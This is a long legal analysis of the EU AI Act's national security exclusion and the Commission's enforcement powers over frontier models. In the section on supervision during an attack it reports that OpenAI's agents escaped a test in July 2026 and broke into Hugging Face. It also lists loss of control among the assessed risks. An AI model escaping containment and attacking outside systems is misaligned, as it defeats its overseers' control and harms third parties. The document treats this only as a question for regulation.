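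Vogiatzoglou also traces the wording to the proposed ePrivacy Regulation, which was meant to replace the directive that the Court had just interpreted. In 2021, after the judgment, the member states sought to add an exclusion to the proposal that covered both public and private actors. The Commission later decided to withdraw the proposal, but the AI Act uses almost the same wording, so she has good grounds for seeing the exclusion as a response to the Court.

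Even if Article 2(3) was worded in response to a judgment, it does not necessarily breach that judgment. Parliament and the Council wrote the AI Act and, as the legislature, may limit its reach. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court explained that its 2006 passenger data case came out differently because the older directive had a broader exclusion. If the outcome depends on how an exclusion is worded, the legislature can choose the broader wording.

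Parliament and the Council can change the result of the Court's interpretation of a directive by passing a different law, but its interpretation of a treaty article binds them as the treaty does. In the part of the judgment that interprets the treaty, the Court held that a state cannot escape an applicable EU law merely by invoking national security. This does not require the Union to pass a law on every security contractor's software.

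Constantino and van der Linden conclude from the same judgment that the treaty did not require the AI Act to exempt national security. They seem right. Their conclusion weakens Recital 24 where it relies on Article 4(2), but it also means that the exclusion was a political choice, which Parliament and the Council were free to make and could narrow by amending the Act. On compatibility, the reply to Vogiatzoglou is therefore stronger than her objection.

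### What a court could do

Courts still have considerable room to interpret the clause. Suppose a border agency uses an AI system to pick out travellers for questioning, one of them sues, and the government answers that the system serves national security. The national court can ask the Court of Justice what "exclusively" and "national security purposes" mean, and the Court of Justice usually reads exceptions strictly. It could hold that the Act applies unless the government shows that the system serves national security rather than ordinary border management.

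Even if the exclusion applies, it exempts the government only from the AI Act. Verfassungsblog gives the example of an AI system that uses personal data originally collected by an internet provider. EU data protection law, and with it the Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights, can still apply to that system. Data protection law provides no such check on a system that processes no personal data.

Striking the clause down would be much harder. The deadline for asking the Court directly to annul the Act passed in autumn 2024, although a national court can still refer a question about its validity. The Court would then have to find that the exclusion breaches a higher rule, such as a Charter right, which is difficult to establish when the complaint is about a decision not to regulate something. Partial annulment would not help much either, because without the words "regardless of the type of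 entity" the clause would still exclude systems according to their purpose. Only Parliament and the Council can add wording that places duties on contractors.

No court had ruled on Article 2(3) when Vogiatzoglou wrote in December 2024. She noted that, until a case reaches the Court, the Commission and the national authorities must ensure that the exclusion is applied strictly, and national practice may differ considerably.

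### Comparable clauses in other laws

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) excludes data processing in the course of activities outside EU law. It gives national security as an example of such activities in a recital, not in an article. In a 2021 case about Latvian drivers' penalty points, the Court limited this exclusion to processing by state authorities to safeguard national security or in activities of the same kind. A private contractor therefore has a weaker claim to exemption under the GDPR than under the AI Act.

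The NIS2 Directive's exclusion depends mainly on who is acting. The directive does not apply to public bodies that work in national security, public security, defence or law enforcement, so it leaves out police forces that the AI Act covers. Private companies are not exempt automatically, but a member state may exempt them from certain duties for their work in these fields or for services they provide exclusively to the exempt public bodies.

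The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for hardware and software, comes closest to the AI Act's wording. It excludes products "developed or modified exclusively" for national security or defence (reproduced by Springlex, 2024), so the exclusion depends on what the manufacturer made the product for. An ordinary program that an intelligence service buys and uses unchanged remains covered by the Cyber Resilience Act, whereas the service's use of an ordinary AI system falls outside the AI Act.

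Negotiators at the Council of Europe, a separate organisation with 46 member states, were drafting an AI convention at the same time. EDRi's *Potential loopholes in the AI Act could allow use of intrusive tech* (September 2023) warned that both sets of negotiators were considering excluding military, defence and national security uses. Constantino and van der Linden record that a December 2023 draft of the convention exempted only "essential" national security interests, but the final text dropped the word. The convention does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to their national security activities, on the understanding that those activities comply with international human rights law and respect democratic institutions.

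Article 2(3) contains no such condition. But the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds all 27 member states, has no general exclusion for national security, so a person whom an intelligence service wrongly targets with an AI system can still bring a human rights claim.

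## Which systems and models the exclusion reaches

The exclusion depends on purpose, so its reach is easiest to see in particular cases. The most detailed official reading of Article 2(3) is in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. About a year after they appeared, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any enforcement action over the prohibited practices, so most answers about the exclusion are still predictions.

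### Targeting software sold only to an army

If a company develops AI software that finds tanks in satellite images and ranks them as targets, and sells it only to an army, the Act does not apply because the software is placed on the market exclusively for a military purpose. The company does not have to show through a conformity assessment that the software meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and the army has no duties as a deployer.

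The main doubt is how anyone would prove that a system serves the excluded purposes "exclusively". The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider writes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, and a court would probably look at the same documents to decide this. A brochure that also offers the software to coastguards would count against the company. *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) gives a real example, IndraMind. The Spanish company Indra designed it to automate critical operations in defence, but also aims it at modernising civil infrastructure.

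### One image-recognition system for an army and border police

If a company sells the same image-recognition system to an army and to border police, the system falls within the Act under Recital 24, and the company must make it comply. The European Commission gives a similar example of a company that offers remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for both law enforcement and national security.

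The border police have duties of their own as deployers. Annex III of the Act (reproduced by SpringLex) lists high-risk uses in border control, including systems that assess whether a traveller poses a security risk and systems that identify people at the border. The Digital Omnibus deferred the high-risk rules, which now start in December 2027 for border control (*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*), but the Act's prohibitions already apply.

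The army can use the system without deployer duties, because Recital 24 preserves the army's freedom to use a product that the Act covers. It is less clear whether the army's copies must comply. The words "in so far" in Article 2(3) suggest that they do not, and that the company could, for example, remove a human-approval step from the army's version. But the guidelines treat a dual-use system as one product and do not explain how different two versions must be to count as separate systems. The company's simplest solution is to sell the compliant version to both customers.

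A government might also claim that its border police use the system for national security. That claim would be hard to defend for routine border control, which the Act explicitly regulates. According to the guidelines, the Act also covers the activities of Frontex, the EU's border agency. The claim would be stronger for an operation to catch foreign saboteurs crossing the border.

### A military drone lent to police for a public event

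Under Recital 24, a military system falls within the Act when someone uses it for another purpose, even temporarily. If an army lends the police a surveillance drone for a football final, the police, as the new user, must ensure that it complies. The European Commission adds that they must check this before using it. The purpose would still be policing if an army crew flew the drone for them.

The police's duties depend on what the software does. If it only estimates the size of the crowd, they may have few duties. If it compares faces with a watchlist as people arrive, it is performing real-time remote biometric identification, which Article 5 generally prohibits police from using in public places. The exceptions are for finding missing people, victims of certain crimes and suspects in certain serious crimes, and for preventing imminent threats to life or threats of terrorism. Even then,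 the police need a national law that permits the use and, as a rule, prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority.

Constantino and van der Linden think that a repurposed military system would probably be high-risk, and they ask what would guarantee that its new users meet the requirements. Under Article 25 of the Act, someone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. It is uncertain whether this covers a system that was previously outside the Act. If it does, then once the high-risk rules apply, a police force that borrows a military drone, even briefly, could become responsible for documenting a product whose training data are a military secret.

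Terrorism complicates the case further because the Court of Justice treats it as a threat to national security, while Article 5 treats preventing a terrorist attack as police work that the Act regulates. The guidelines suggest that the Act would not cover an intelligence service flying the same drone over the same match to look for the same suspect. The legal test is the purpose of the use, but in practice the user's identity will often be the best evidence of that purpose.

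Missions abroad raise a similar problem. While the Act was still a draft, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022) asked whether soldiers who use biometric identification on a peacekeeping or humanitarian mission have a military purpose, and whether civilian staff on an EU security mission do. The final Recital 24 partly resolves this, because it lists humanitarian purposes among those that bring a military system within the Act, but it does not mention peacekeeping.

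### A private contractor working for an intelligence service

If an intelligence service hires a private firm to search public social media posts with AI and flag possible terrorists, the firm's work should fall outside the Act, provided that it serves national security exclusively. Under Article 2(3), it makes no difference that the firm is private. The European Commission gives the example of an intelligence agency that asks a private operator to gather intelligence with real-time biometric identification, which is also outside the Act.

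That condition could fail in two ways. The firm might use the same tool to screen customers for a bank, which would give the system a second, civilian purpose. Or the service might pass the flagged names to the police for a criminal investigation. Neither the Act nor the guidelines settle whether the original analysis would then still count as exclusively for national security.

Constantino and van der Linden describe how such a tool could flag the wrong person, who then comes under surveillance and, in the worst case, faces prosecution for a crime that never happened. If the exclusion applies, this person cannot rely on the AI Act against the firm. Data protection law may still help, since its national security exclusion is narrower for private companies.

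### An intelligence service using a commercial frontier model

Article 2(3) excludes certain AI systems but does not mention AI models. The same article's exclusions for scientific research and for development before release mention both, which suggests that Parliament and the Council could have excluded military models and did not. This matters because the Act's duties for frontier companies attach to the model. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), the reason for regulating models is that a model acquires its capabilities in training, every system built on it inherits them, and no single application reveals them all.

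If an intelligence service uses a commercial frontier model to translate and summarise intercepted messages, the system it builds around the model is outside the Act. The company that released the model still has duties to the Commission, because it also supplies the model to ordinary customers. Delivering a copy to a classified server would not change this. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list copying a model onto a customer's own infrastructure as one way of placing it on the market, along with providing access over the internet.

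It is less clear how those duties work once the service has the model. The provider of a model with systemic risk must report serious incidents, but it may never learn of one that occurs on a classified server. The government could also rely on Article 346 TFEU to withhold the details.

A version made specially for an intelligence service would cause more difficulty. Besliu reports that the American company Anthropic resisted pressure from the Pentagon to remove safeguards against using its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. If a company removed such safeguards for a European intelligence service, the result would still be the same model under the European Commission's guidelines, because all later development by the provider is part of one model's lifecycle. The Commission could therefore claim to supervise the intelligence version as well.

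The government could answer with the first sentence of Article 2(3), under which the Act must not affect the states' national security competences "in any event". That sentence applies to the whole Act, including its rules on models. The Commission could reply, as the Court did in the surveillance cases, that a state's freedom to choose its security measures does not exempt a company from ordinary EU rules. This reply is convincing for the model on general sale but weaker for a version that only the service can use, because restricting the company would then directly limit the service's own tools.

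### A model built for one defence ministry alone

The most difficult case arises when a ministry pays a company to train a new language model on classified reports, solely for the ministry's use. Read literally, the Act seems to apply, because the company supplies a general-purpose model for payment and nothing in the European Commission's examples requires a second customer. Among other duties, the company would then have to publish a summary of its classified training data. This would be a strange outcome, since the finished military system would be outside the Act.

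The problem would not arise for many military models because they are not general-purpose. Under the Commission's indicative test, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (the basic calculations a computer performs) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that only recognises tanks would not qualify, however much computing power its training took.

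A defence ministry can also have a company adapt an existing model, and will probably choose this cheaper route if it wants a capable language model. The company then normally becomes the provider of a new model only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the adaptation would have to exceed 10²⁵. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach this level, so the original developer usually remains the only provider.

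If a ministry trains a model itself, it does not supply the model to anyone, and placing on the market requires supply "in the course of a commercial activity". But the Commission's guidelines include, among their examples of placing on the market, internal use that affects the rights of people in the Union. Taken literally, this would cover a ministry's own model that helps decide whom to watch. The Commission's example fits poorly with the Act's definition, and the guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment.

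A court could also read Article 2(3) as covering the specially commissioned model if that model exists only as part of an excluded system. The reasons in Recital 24 apply to such a model as much as to the software around it. But the Court interprets exceptions strictly, and the article mentions models in other paragraphs but not in this one. The Commission's guidelines do not resolve the question, because they define who is a provider and when a model is on the market without discussing military or national security use. A court would probably try to avoid forcing a ministry's supplier to publish information about classified data, and it could rely on the sentence protecting national competences. This argument would fail if the company also sold the model to civilian customers.

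### Objections about policing, borders and reuse

Civil society groups worry more about governments misusing the national security label than about these technical gaps. Verfassungsblog cites criticism from ECNL, the European Disability Forum and the Center for Democracy and Technology, which fear that governments will invoke national security for AI that interferes with human rights in other fields, such as border management. Constantino and van der Linden add that people use "national security" for different bodies, from secret services to police intelligence units.

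Statewatch's *Cop out security exemptions in the Artificial Intelligence Act* gives examples of AI uses that the exclusion might cover, all suggested in studies for EU institutions: detecting "irregular travelling patterns", measuring how well migrants integrate and assigning asylum seekers to detention centres. Statewatch knows of no current use of AI in any of these ways. All three are policing or migration tasks, so a government would have to relabel them as national security to exempt them from the Act.

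Critics cite Pegasus as a precedent for such relabelling. Pegasus is spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group that can read a phone's messages and switch on its microphone. From 2021, investigators found traces of it on the phones of journalists and opposition politicians in several member states, including Hungary and Poland. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou writes on Verfassungsblog that the affair set "a bad precedent", because governments invoked national security broadly to avoid EU oversight. The affair is good evidence that governments will do this, but weaker evidence about the AI Act, because the Act did not yet exist and its exclusion contains the word "exclusively".

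Another problem arises even if governments use the label honestly. Aljosa Ajanovic, a policy adviser at the digital rights group EDRi, told Besliu that checking a military system only when it enters civilian use is too late, because by then regulators can no longer fully examine how the developers collected data or what assumptions they built in. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX warned that systems trained under military conditions might not meet civilian standards.

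Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify replied that defence systems already have to meet procurement, certification and operational standards. A drone that meets those standards may be reliable but still recognise faces in a football crowd less accurately for some ethnic groups. Ajanovic's objection is more serious for the Act itself, because Recital 24 provides for the possibility that military systems will move into civilian use and makes the new user responsible for compliance.

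### How far other rules limit misuse

The word "exclusively" most directly addresses the fear that governments will relabel other uses of AI as national security. The European Commission treats all police work against crime and threats to public security as within the Act's scope. It also notes that the Court of Justice has refused to treat road safety or the organisation of the courts as national security. But someone has to check a government's claim that a system is excluded, and a regulator may not get access to the files it would need.

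Governments may also gain less from relabelling police systems as national security than the critics assume, because the Act already gives the police several exceptions, such as registering high-risk systems in a non-public part of the EU database. The incentive to relabel is strongest where the Act bans a practice outright, such as predicting solely from a person's profile whether they will commit a crime.

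Data protection law and the European Convention on Human Rights also limit what a government gains from relabelling a system as national security. Border and policing systems nearly always process personal data, and much of it comes from airlines, telecoms companies or other authorities that EU law covers, so data protection law would often still apply. The Convention is hard to rely on in practice, because a person has to bring a claim, usually after the harm, and may never find out that an AI system selected them.

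Supporters of the exclusion can point to states' need for secrecy. Cheverton (2025), in *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense*, a paper for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warns that registers of AI models could create a security risk. Even if a register left out defence tools, hostile actors might use it to study the commercial models those tools are built on. This is a good reason to restrict access to the information, but not to deny it to everyone independent. The non-public part of the EU database shows that regulators can keep registrations confidential.

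### Effects on defence buyers and suppliers

Cheverton argues that exclusions protect armed forces less than those forces expect, because they buy from a market shaped by civilian rules. Rules on general-purpose AI can change which products are available, even to exempt buyers. Restrictions on AI in policing can also make tools for counterterrorism and covert surveillance more expensive, because suppliers have to spread their costs over fewer customers. The paper identifies possible effects but does not measure them, and the AI company PrimerAI sponsored it.

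The effect on frontier models depends on whether EU rules change the model itself. Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing views. On the first, a company can sell the same trained model everywhere and only has to prepare more documentation for European customers. On the second, the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice, which providers may follow to show compliance, apply to the model itself. Companies that sign the code would then follow it everywhere, because separate models for each market would cost too much. If the second view is right, a military cyber unit could find that a commercial model it buys refuses to write attack code, even though the Act does not cover the unit's own use. The unit would have to negotiate a special version or use a less restricted model.

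Suppliers of finished systems have a similar choice. Vogiatzoglou writes on Verfassungsblog that companies serving both security agencies and other customers will have to develop at least two types of system, including one that complies with the Act. Recital 24 does not require separate versions, because an army may buy the compliant one. She also doubts that a separate version would be profitable, because the Act's requirements are fairly basic. An army that wants software without them may therefore have to pay for its development. If it buys the standard product instead, it will get features designed for the border police.

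## What the AI Act lets the Commission do about security risks from frontier models

Armies and intelligence services may use AI outside the AI Act, but a company that sells a frontier model to the public in Europe is bound by it. The Act treats a dangerous model roughly as product law treats a defective product. The company must look for risks, reduce them and report serious incidents, and the Commission can demand a recall.

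### Systemic risk and the duties in Article 55

The duties in Article 55 depend on the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), which has three parts (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the Union market, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale "across the value chain", for example from a model into the products other companies build on it.

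The AI Act's definition of systemic risk mentions public security but not national security. This makes little difference to the provider, because an attack serious enough to threaten national security, such as one that causes a long blackout, would nearly always harm public security too.

Scale matters more, because Article 55 concerns risks "at Union level" rather than threats to one state. A campaign against three hospitals in every member state would easily qualify, but a model unusually good at forging one small country's digital identity cards would be a harder case. Recital 110 of the Act gives broader examples, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and harm to democratic processes.

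A model enters this category if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*. That is a hundred times the Commission's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

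Article 55 then places four duties on the provider:

- It must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm.
- It must assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use.
- It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate.
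- It must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run it without the company's safeguards.

### The Code of Practice's risks and deadlines

Article 55 does not specify which dangers a provider has to test for. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, is more specific. Its safety and security chapter requires every signatory with a systemic-risk model to assess four risks:

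- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale

Signatories also have to look for other systemic risks. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) quotes the Commission's own list, which adds threats to fundamental rights. Biological weapons are more clearly covered by the Commission's supervision of models than by its Action Plan on cybersecurity. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in the autumn of 2026 that current risks were mainly in cybersecurity. But she warned that powerful models might later help people develop biological weapons, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

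The Code also turns "without undue delay" into deadlines, which run from the time the provider learns of its model's involvement:

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

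The provider then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. These deadlines suit supervision better than emergency response. A hospital under the NIS2 Directive has to send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. By the time the model's provider reports the same attack, the hospital may have been working from paper records for most of a week.

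Signing the Code is voluntary. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while Meta has not signed. Under Article 55, a provider that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Meta therefore has the same legal duties as OpenAI but no agreed set of measures for meeting them.

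The Code also requires signatories to use qualified independent evaluators and give the AI Office any reports from them. The European Commission concedes that most leading evaluators are outside the Union, and it plans to support a European evaluation capacity in 2027.

### The powers in force since 2 August 2026

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. A national market surveillance authority concerned about a model can ask the Commission to use this power. Providers had to comply from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce the rules until August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

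If the Commission suspected that a model would help users write ransomware despite its safeguards, it would probably start with an information request under Article 91. It can ask for the provider's test records and anything else it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, set a deadline and mention the fines for false, incomplete or misleading answers.

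If the answers to an information request are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 after consulting the AI Board, in which the member states are represented. It can also evaluate a model without first requesting information in order to investigate systemic risks at Union level, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission may appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code.

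*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how much access the Commission can request. Its evaluators may get the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access that the provider's employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would record the evaluators' tests, which is sensible because a company that could see the test questions might adjust the model to pass them. When choosing outside experts, the Commission has to consider any contracts they had with the provider over at least the previous 12 months. That could rule out some of the best-qualified evaluators, who may have gained their experience by working for the same developers.

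Article 93 goes further and lets the Commission request changes. The Commission can tell a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and copyright, but the article oddly does not mention the security duties in Article 55. Before demanding better safeguards for the ransomware-writing model, the Commission would have to evaluate it and find "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". Restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model requires only that this be "necessary and appropriate". As the article is written, a recall might therefore be easier to order than a better safeguard, though proportionality would normally oblige the Commission to try the milder measure first. If the provider offers commitments to fix the problem, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

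The Commission can enforce all of these requests with fines. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, it can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, ignores an information request, refuses access or fails to carry out a requested measure. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Because Article 101 covers infringements of the Act in general, the Commission can also fine a provider for breaching Article 55, which Article 93 leaves out.

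Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose the fine. Each new investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court.

The implementing regulation gives the Commission a faster power. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act covers. This requires a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act, so the Commission cannot use the power against a dangerous model whose provider has complied with the Act. A provider might also challenge the power itself, because Articles 91 to 93 do not mention interim measures. The Commission adopted the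 regulation under provisions that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines, and it is debatable whether those provisions also let it block a product.

According to Mondaq, the Commission's AI Office also oversees AI systems built on a model from the same provider or another company in its group, and it can inspect the provider's premises and interview people there. These powers would cover a developer's own chatbot or agent. The Act's articles on models contain no equivalent right to enter premises.

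### The first requests and the 36-person team

The Commission first used its powers on 29 August 2026, less than four weeks after it received them. Mondaq describes two sets of information requests. One covered safety and security, including how companies use external evaluators and monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

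The number of companies that received security questions is uncertain. Some news reports have treated 30 as the number under scrutiny for security, but Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* gives it as the total for both subjects, and the Commission did not publish a list of recipients. Virkkunen later said that the security questions went to all the main AI companies.

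A Commission spokesman said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control, and that the Commission could restrict or recall a model in extreme cases (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026). By then, the Commission had only asked questions. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The report probably did not refer to formal proceedings, since Virkkunen still described investigations as a possible next step in November, after the Commission had sent the two companies further questions about incidents (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). Those questions were still the main enforcement news in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) on 24 November.

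*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* describes outside help from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, a lead scientific adviser from Oxford and a tool for whistleblowers. A team of 36 can read the answers to a few dozen information requests, but it would find it much harder to test several frontier models in depth at once, each with new versions every few months. Article 93 makes mitigation orders depend on that kind of evaluation.

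Politics may limit enforcement as much as staffing does. Soares reports that when the EU fined Google €890 million under another digital law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and warned of serious consequences. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI argued that the first three to six months would "set the tone for years" and urged the Commission to use its powers early.

### What supervision can do during an attack

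If a gang uses a commercial model to encrypt a hospital's records, the Commission can only ask the provider what happened and later require stronger safeguards. The provider can close the gang's accounts at once if it finds them, while the police and the hospital's technicians deal with the attack.

Even an immediate ban on a model would do little to stop an attack already under way. The Commission can take a model off the Union market, but a gang outside the Union could keep using it, while European hospitals that rely on the same model to find weaknesses in their own software would lose it. The Commission's powers are more useful before an attack, when a provider can still make the model refuse dangerous requests or detect suspicious accounts.

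The Commission could do more if the provider itself were running the model that caused the attack, as in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The Commission supervises OpenAI, and an order to stop the test would have stopped the part of the attack that OpenAI was running. But the Commission could give such an order only if the Act covers the model during internal testing, and Constantin notes that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches.

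### Models that companies withhold, keep or give away

The Act applies to models placed on the Union market, wherever their providers are based. An American or Chinese firm that sells a frontier model in Europe has the same duties as a French one. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that this broad scope leaves companies few opportunities to avoid the Act by moving.

A company can avoid those duties more simply by not offering the model in Europe. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* states that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market. If a developer gives a model with strong hacking skills to 50 organisations, all in the United States, the Commission probably has no power over it, although a leaked copy could do as much damage in Europe as elsewhere. Giving one bank in Frankfurt access could be enough to give the Commission that power, because supplying a single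 business customer can count as making the model available. The Commission could also argue that the withheld model is a later stage in the lifecycle of one that Europeans already use.

This gives a developer that is nervous about EU supervision a reason not to offer its model to Europeans. European defenders then can't use the model, and the Commission no longer has the right to ask about it.

Whether the Act covers models that a developer uses only inside its own company is harder to settle. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) relies on Recital 97, which exempts some purely internal uses of a model, but not if the model poses systemic risk. Article 55 also covers risks from a model's development, and Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Virkkunen has said the rules cover a model's whole life cycle.

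However, the exclusion for research and development before release is in Article 3, and an article prevails over a recital. A California company that uses an unreleased model to write its own software there has arguably done nothing on the Union market.

The two sides can be partly reconciled. If a company intends to release a model in Europe, it makes sense that it should notify the Commission during development and assess the risks of that stage. Once the company releases the model, the Commission can ask about earlier tests. The Commission's case is much weaker for a model that a company only uses internally. This gap is serious because developers use their most capable models internally before anyone else can. For now, the companies' cooperation partly fills it. Virkkunen told ECO that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents to the AI Office, including some that happened during testing.

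The Commission has the opposite problem with openly released models, because the law applies to them but is difficult to enforce. According to Arab48, an open licence does not exempt a provider from the duties for systemic-risk models, and the August information requests went to Chinese companies too. But once a company has published a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, and a recall cannot delete the copies on thousands of private computers. A fine also has little effect on a firm with no offices, customers or money in the Union.

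A company might also publish a model under a licence that clearly excludes Europe. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a European business that builds the model into a product for the Union market anyway counts as the model's provider. The Commission can then supervise that business, but a small software firm can hardly repeat the safety testing of a company that spent hundreds of millions on training. The Commission still has no authority over an attacker who downloads the model and builds no product. It expects open models to keep closing the gap with the most advanced ones, so this weakness will probably matter more over time.

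### Secrecy and national security

A provider might refuse a Commission request for information on national security grounds, for example if an American agency had tested whether its model could help with nuclear weapons and classified the results. Article 91 contains no such exception, so the provider must still supply the information. Companies and non-EU governments cannot rely on Article 346 TFEU to withhold it, because only member states can invoke that article.

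The provider still has one ground for objection, because the Commission may only demand additional information that is necessary to assess compliance. If a description of the provider's own safeguards would be enough, the provider could object to a request for an intelligence agency's prompts.

The American government has no duties under the AI Act, and the Commission cannot order it to release anything. If American law forbade the company to share the test results, the company would have to break either American or European law. The Commission could fine it for refusing, although a court might find a heavy fine disproportionate if disclosure would have been a crime in the United States. In practice, the Commission could avoid this conflict by using Article 92 to run its own tests of the model for nuclear-weapons risks, which would not reveal what the agency had found. The American government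 could also block those tests by restricting foreign access to the model. The Commission already treats this as a realistic possibility in its Action Plan, which calls for contingency measures in case "a third-country authority" cuts off European access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

Article 78, the Act's confidentiality rule, governs what happens to information after an authority has received it. It does not create a right to refuse to provide that information. The Commission and everyone else who applies the Act must protect trade secrets, source code, public and national security interests, and classified information, a list that Recital 167 largely repeats. They may request only data that are strictly necessary, and must keep the data secure and delete them when they no longer need them. Outside experts who evaluate a model for the Commission must accept the same rules.

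Companies reasonably worry that if the Commission obtains a frontier model's weights, a foreign intelligence service will have one more place to steal them from. Testing the model on the provider's own servers would reduce that risk. The implementing regulation allows this, because the access the Commission requests only has to suit the purpose of the evaluation.

The confidentiality rules in Article 78 do not affect the Commission's rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings. If a provider reports that its model has found a serious flaw in software that hospitals use, the Commission can alert the bodies that protect those hospitals without publishing how the model found the flaw.

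## ENISA, Europol and the EU's intelligence centre

If an AI provider tells the Commission that its model has found a serious flaw in hospital software, the obvious EU body to alert is ENISA, the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity. Europol, the EU's police agency, can help national police if criminals are already exploiting the flaw. If a foreign government may be involved, the EU Intelligence and Analysis Centre can assess the intelligence that national services choose to share. All three bodies mainly support national authorities, and none of them supervises AI providers.

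| | ENISA | Europol | EU Intelligence and Analysis Centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Cybersecurity Act of 2019, under Article 114 TFEU | Europol Regulation of 2016, under Article 88 TFEU | Council decision of 2010 on the EU's diplomatic service |
| Approximate staff | A little over 100 | Well over 1,000 | Around 100 |
| Approximate yearly budget | €25 million | More than €200 million | No separate public figure |
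| Assessing models and threats | Cyber threats, and AI tools for defence | Criminal threats | Foreign and security threats |
| Warning and coordinating | Among cybersecurity authorities | Among police forces | Briefings for EU leaders and governments |
| Responding | Technical help when a state asks | Support for national operations, without arrests | None |

### ENISA's mandate and its limits

The European Commission's *EU cybersecurity policies* dates ENISA to 2005, but the agency worked under temporary mandates until the Cybersecurity Act made it permanent in 2019. Its legal basis is the same power to regulate the EU's internal market that supports the AI Act. The United Kingdom, then a member state, challenged this basis, arguing that the Union could not use a power to align national laws to create an agency that mainly gives advice. The Court of Justice rejected the challenge in 2006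 because expert advice can help states apply common rules in the same way. The EU can therefore base a security agency on market law as long as the agency's work stays close to the rules it supports.

Article 1(2) of the Cybersecurity Act limits this mandate by leaving intact the member states' competences regarding public security, defence, national security and criminal law. ENISA therefore cannot use its mandate to take over work that belongs to a national government. The AI Act's exclusion does not list public security or criminal law. It also works differently, because Article 1(2) does not take any product or company out of the Cybersecurity Act.

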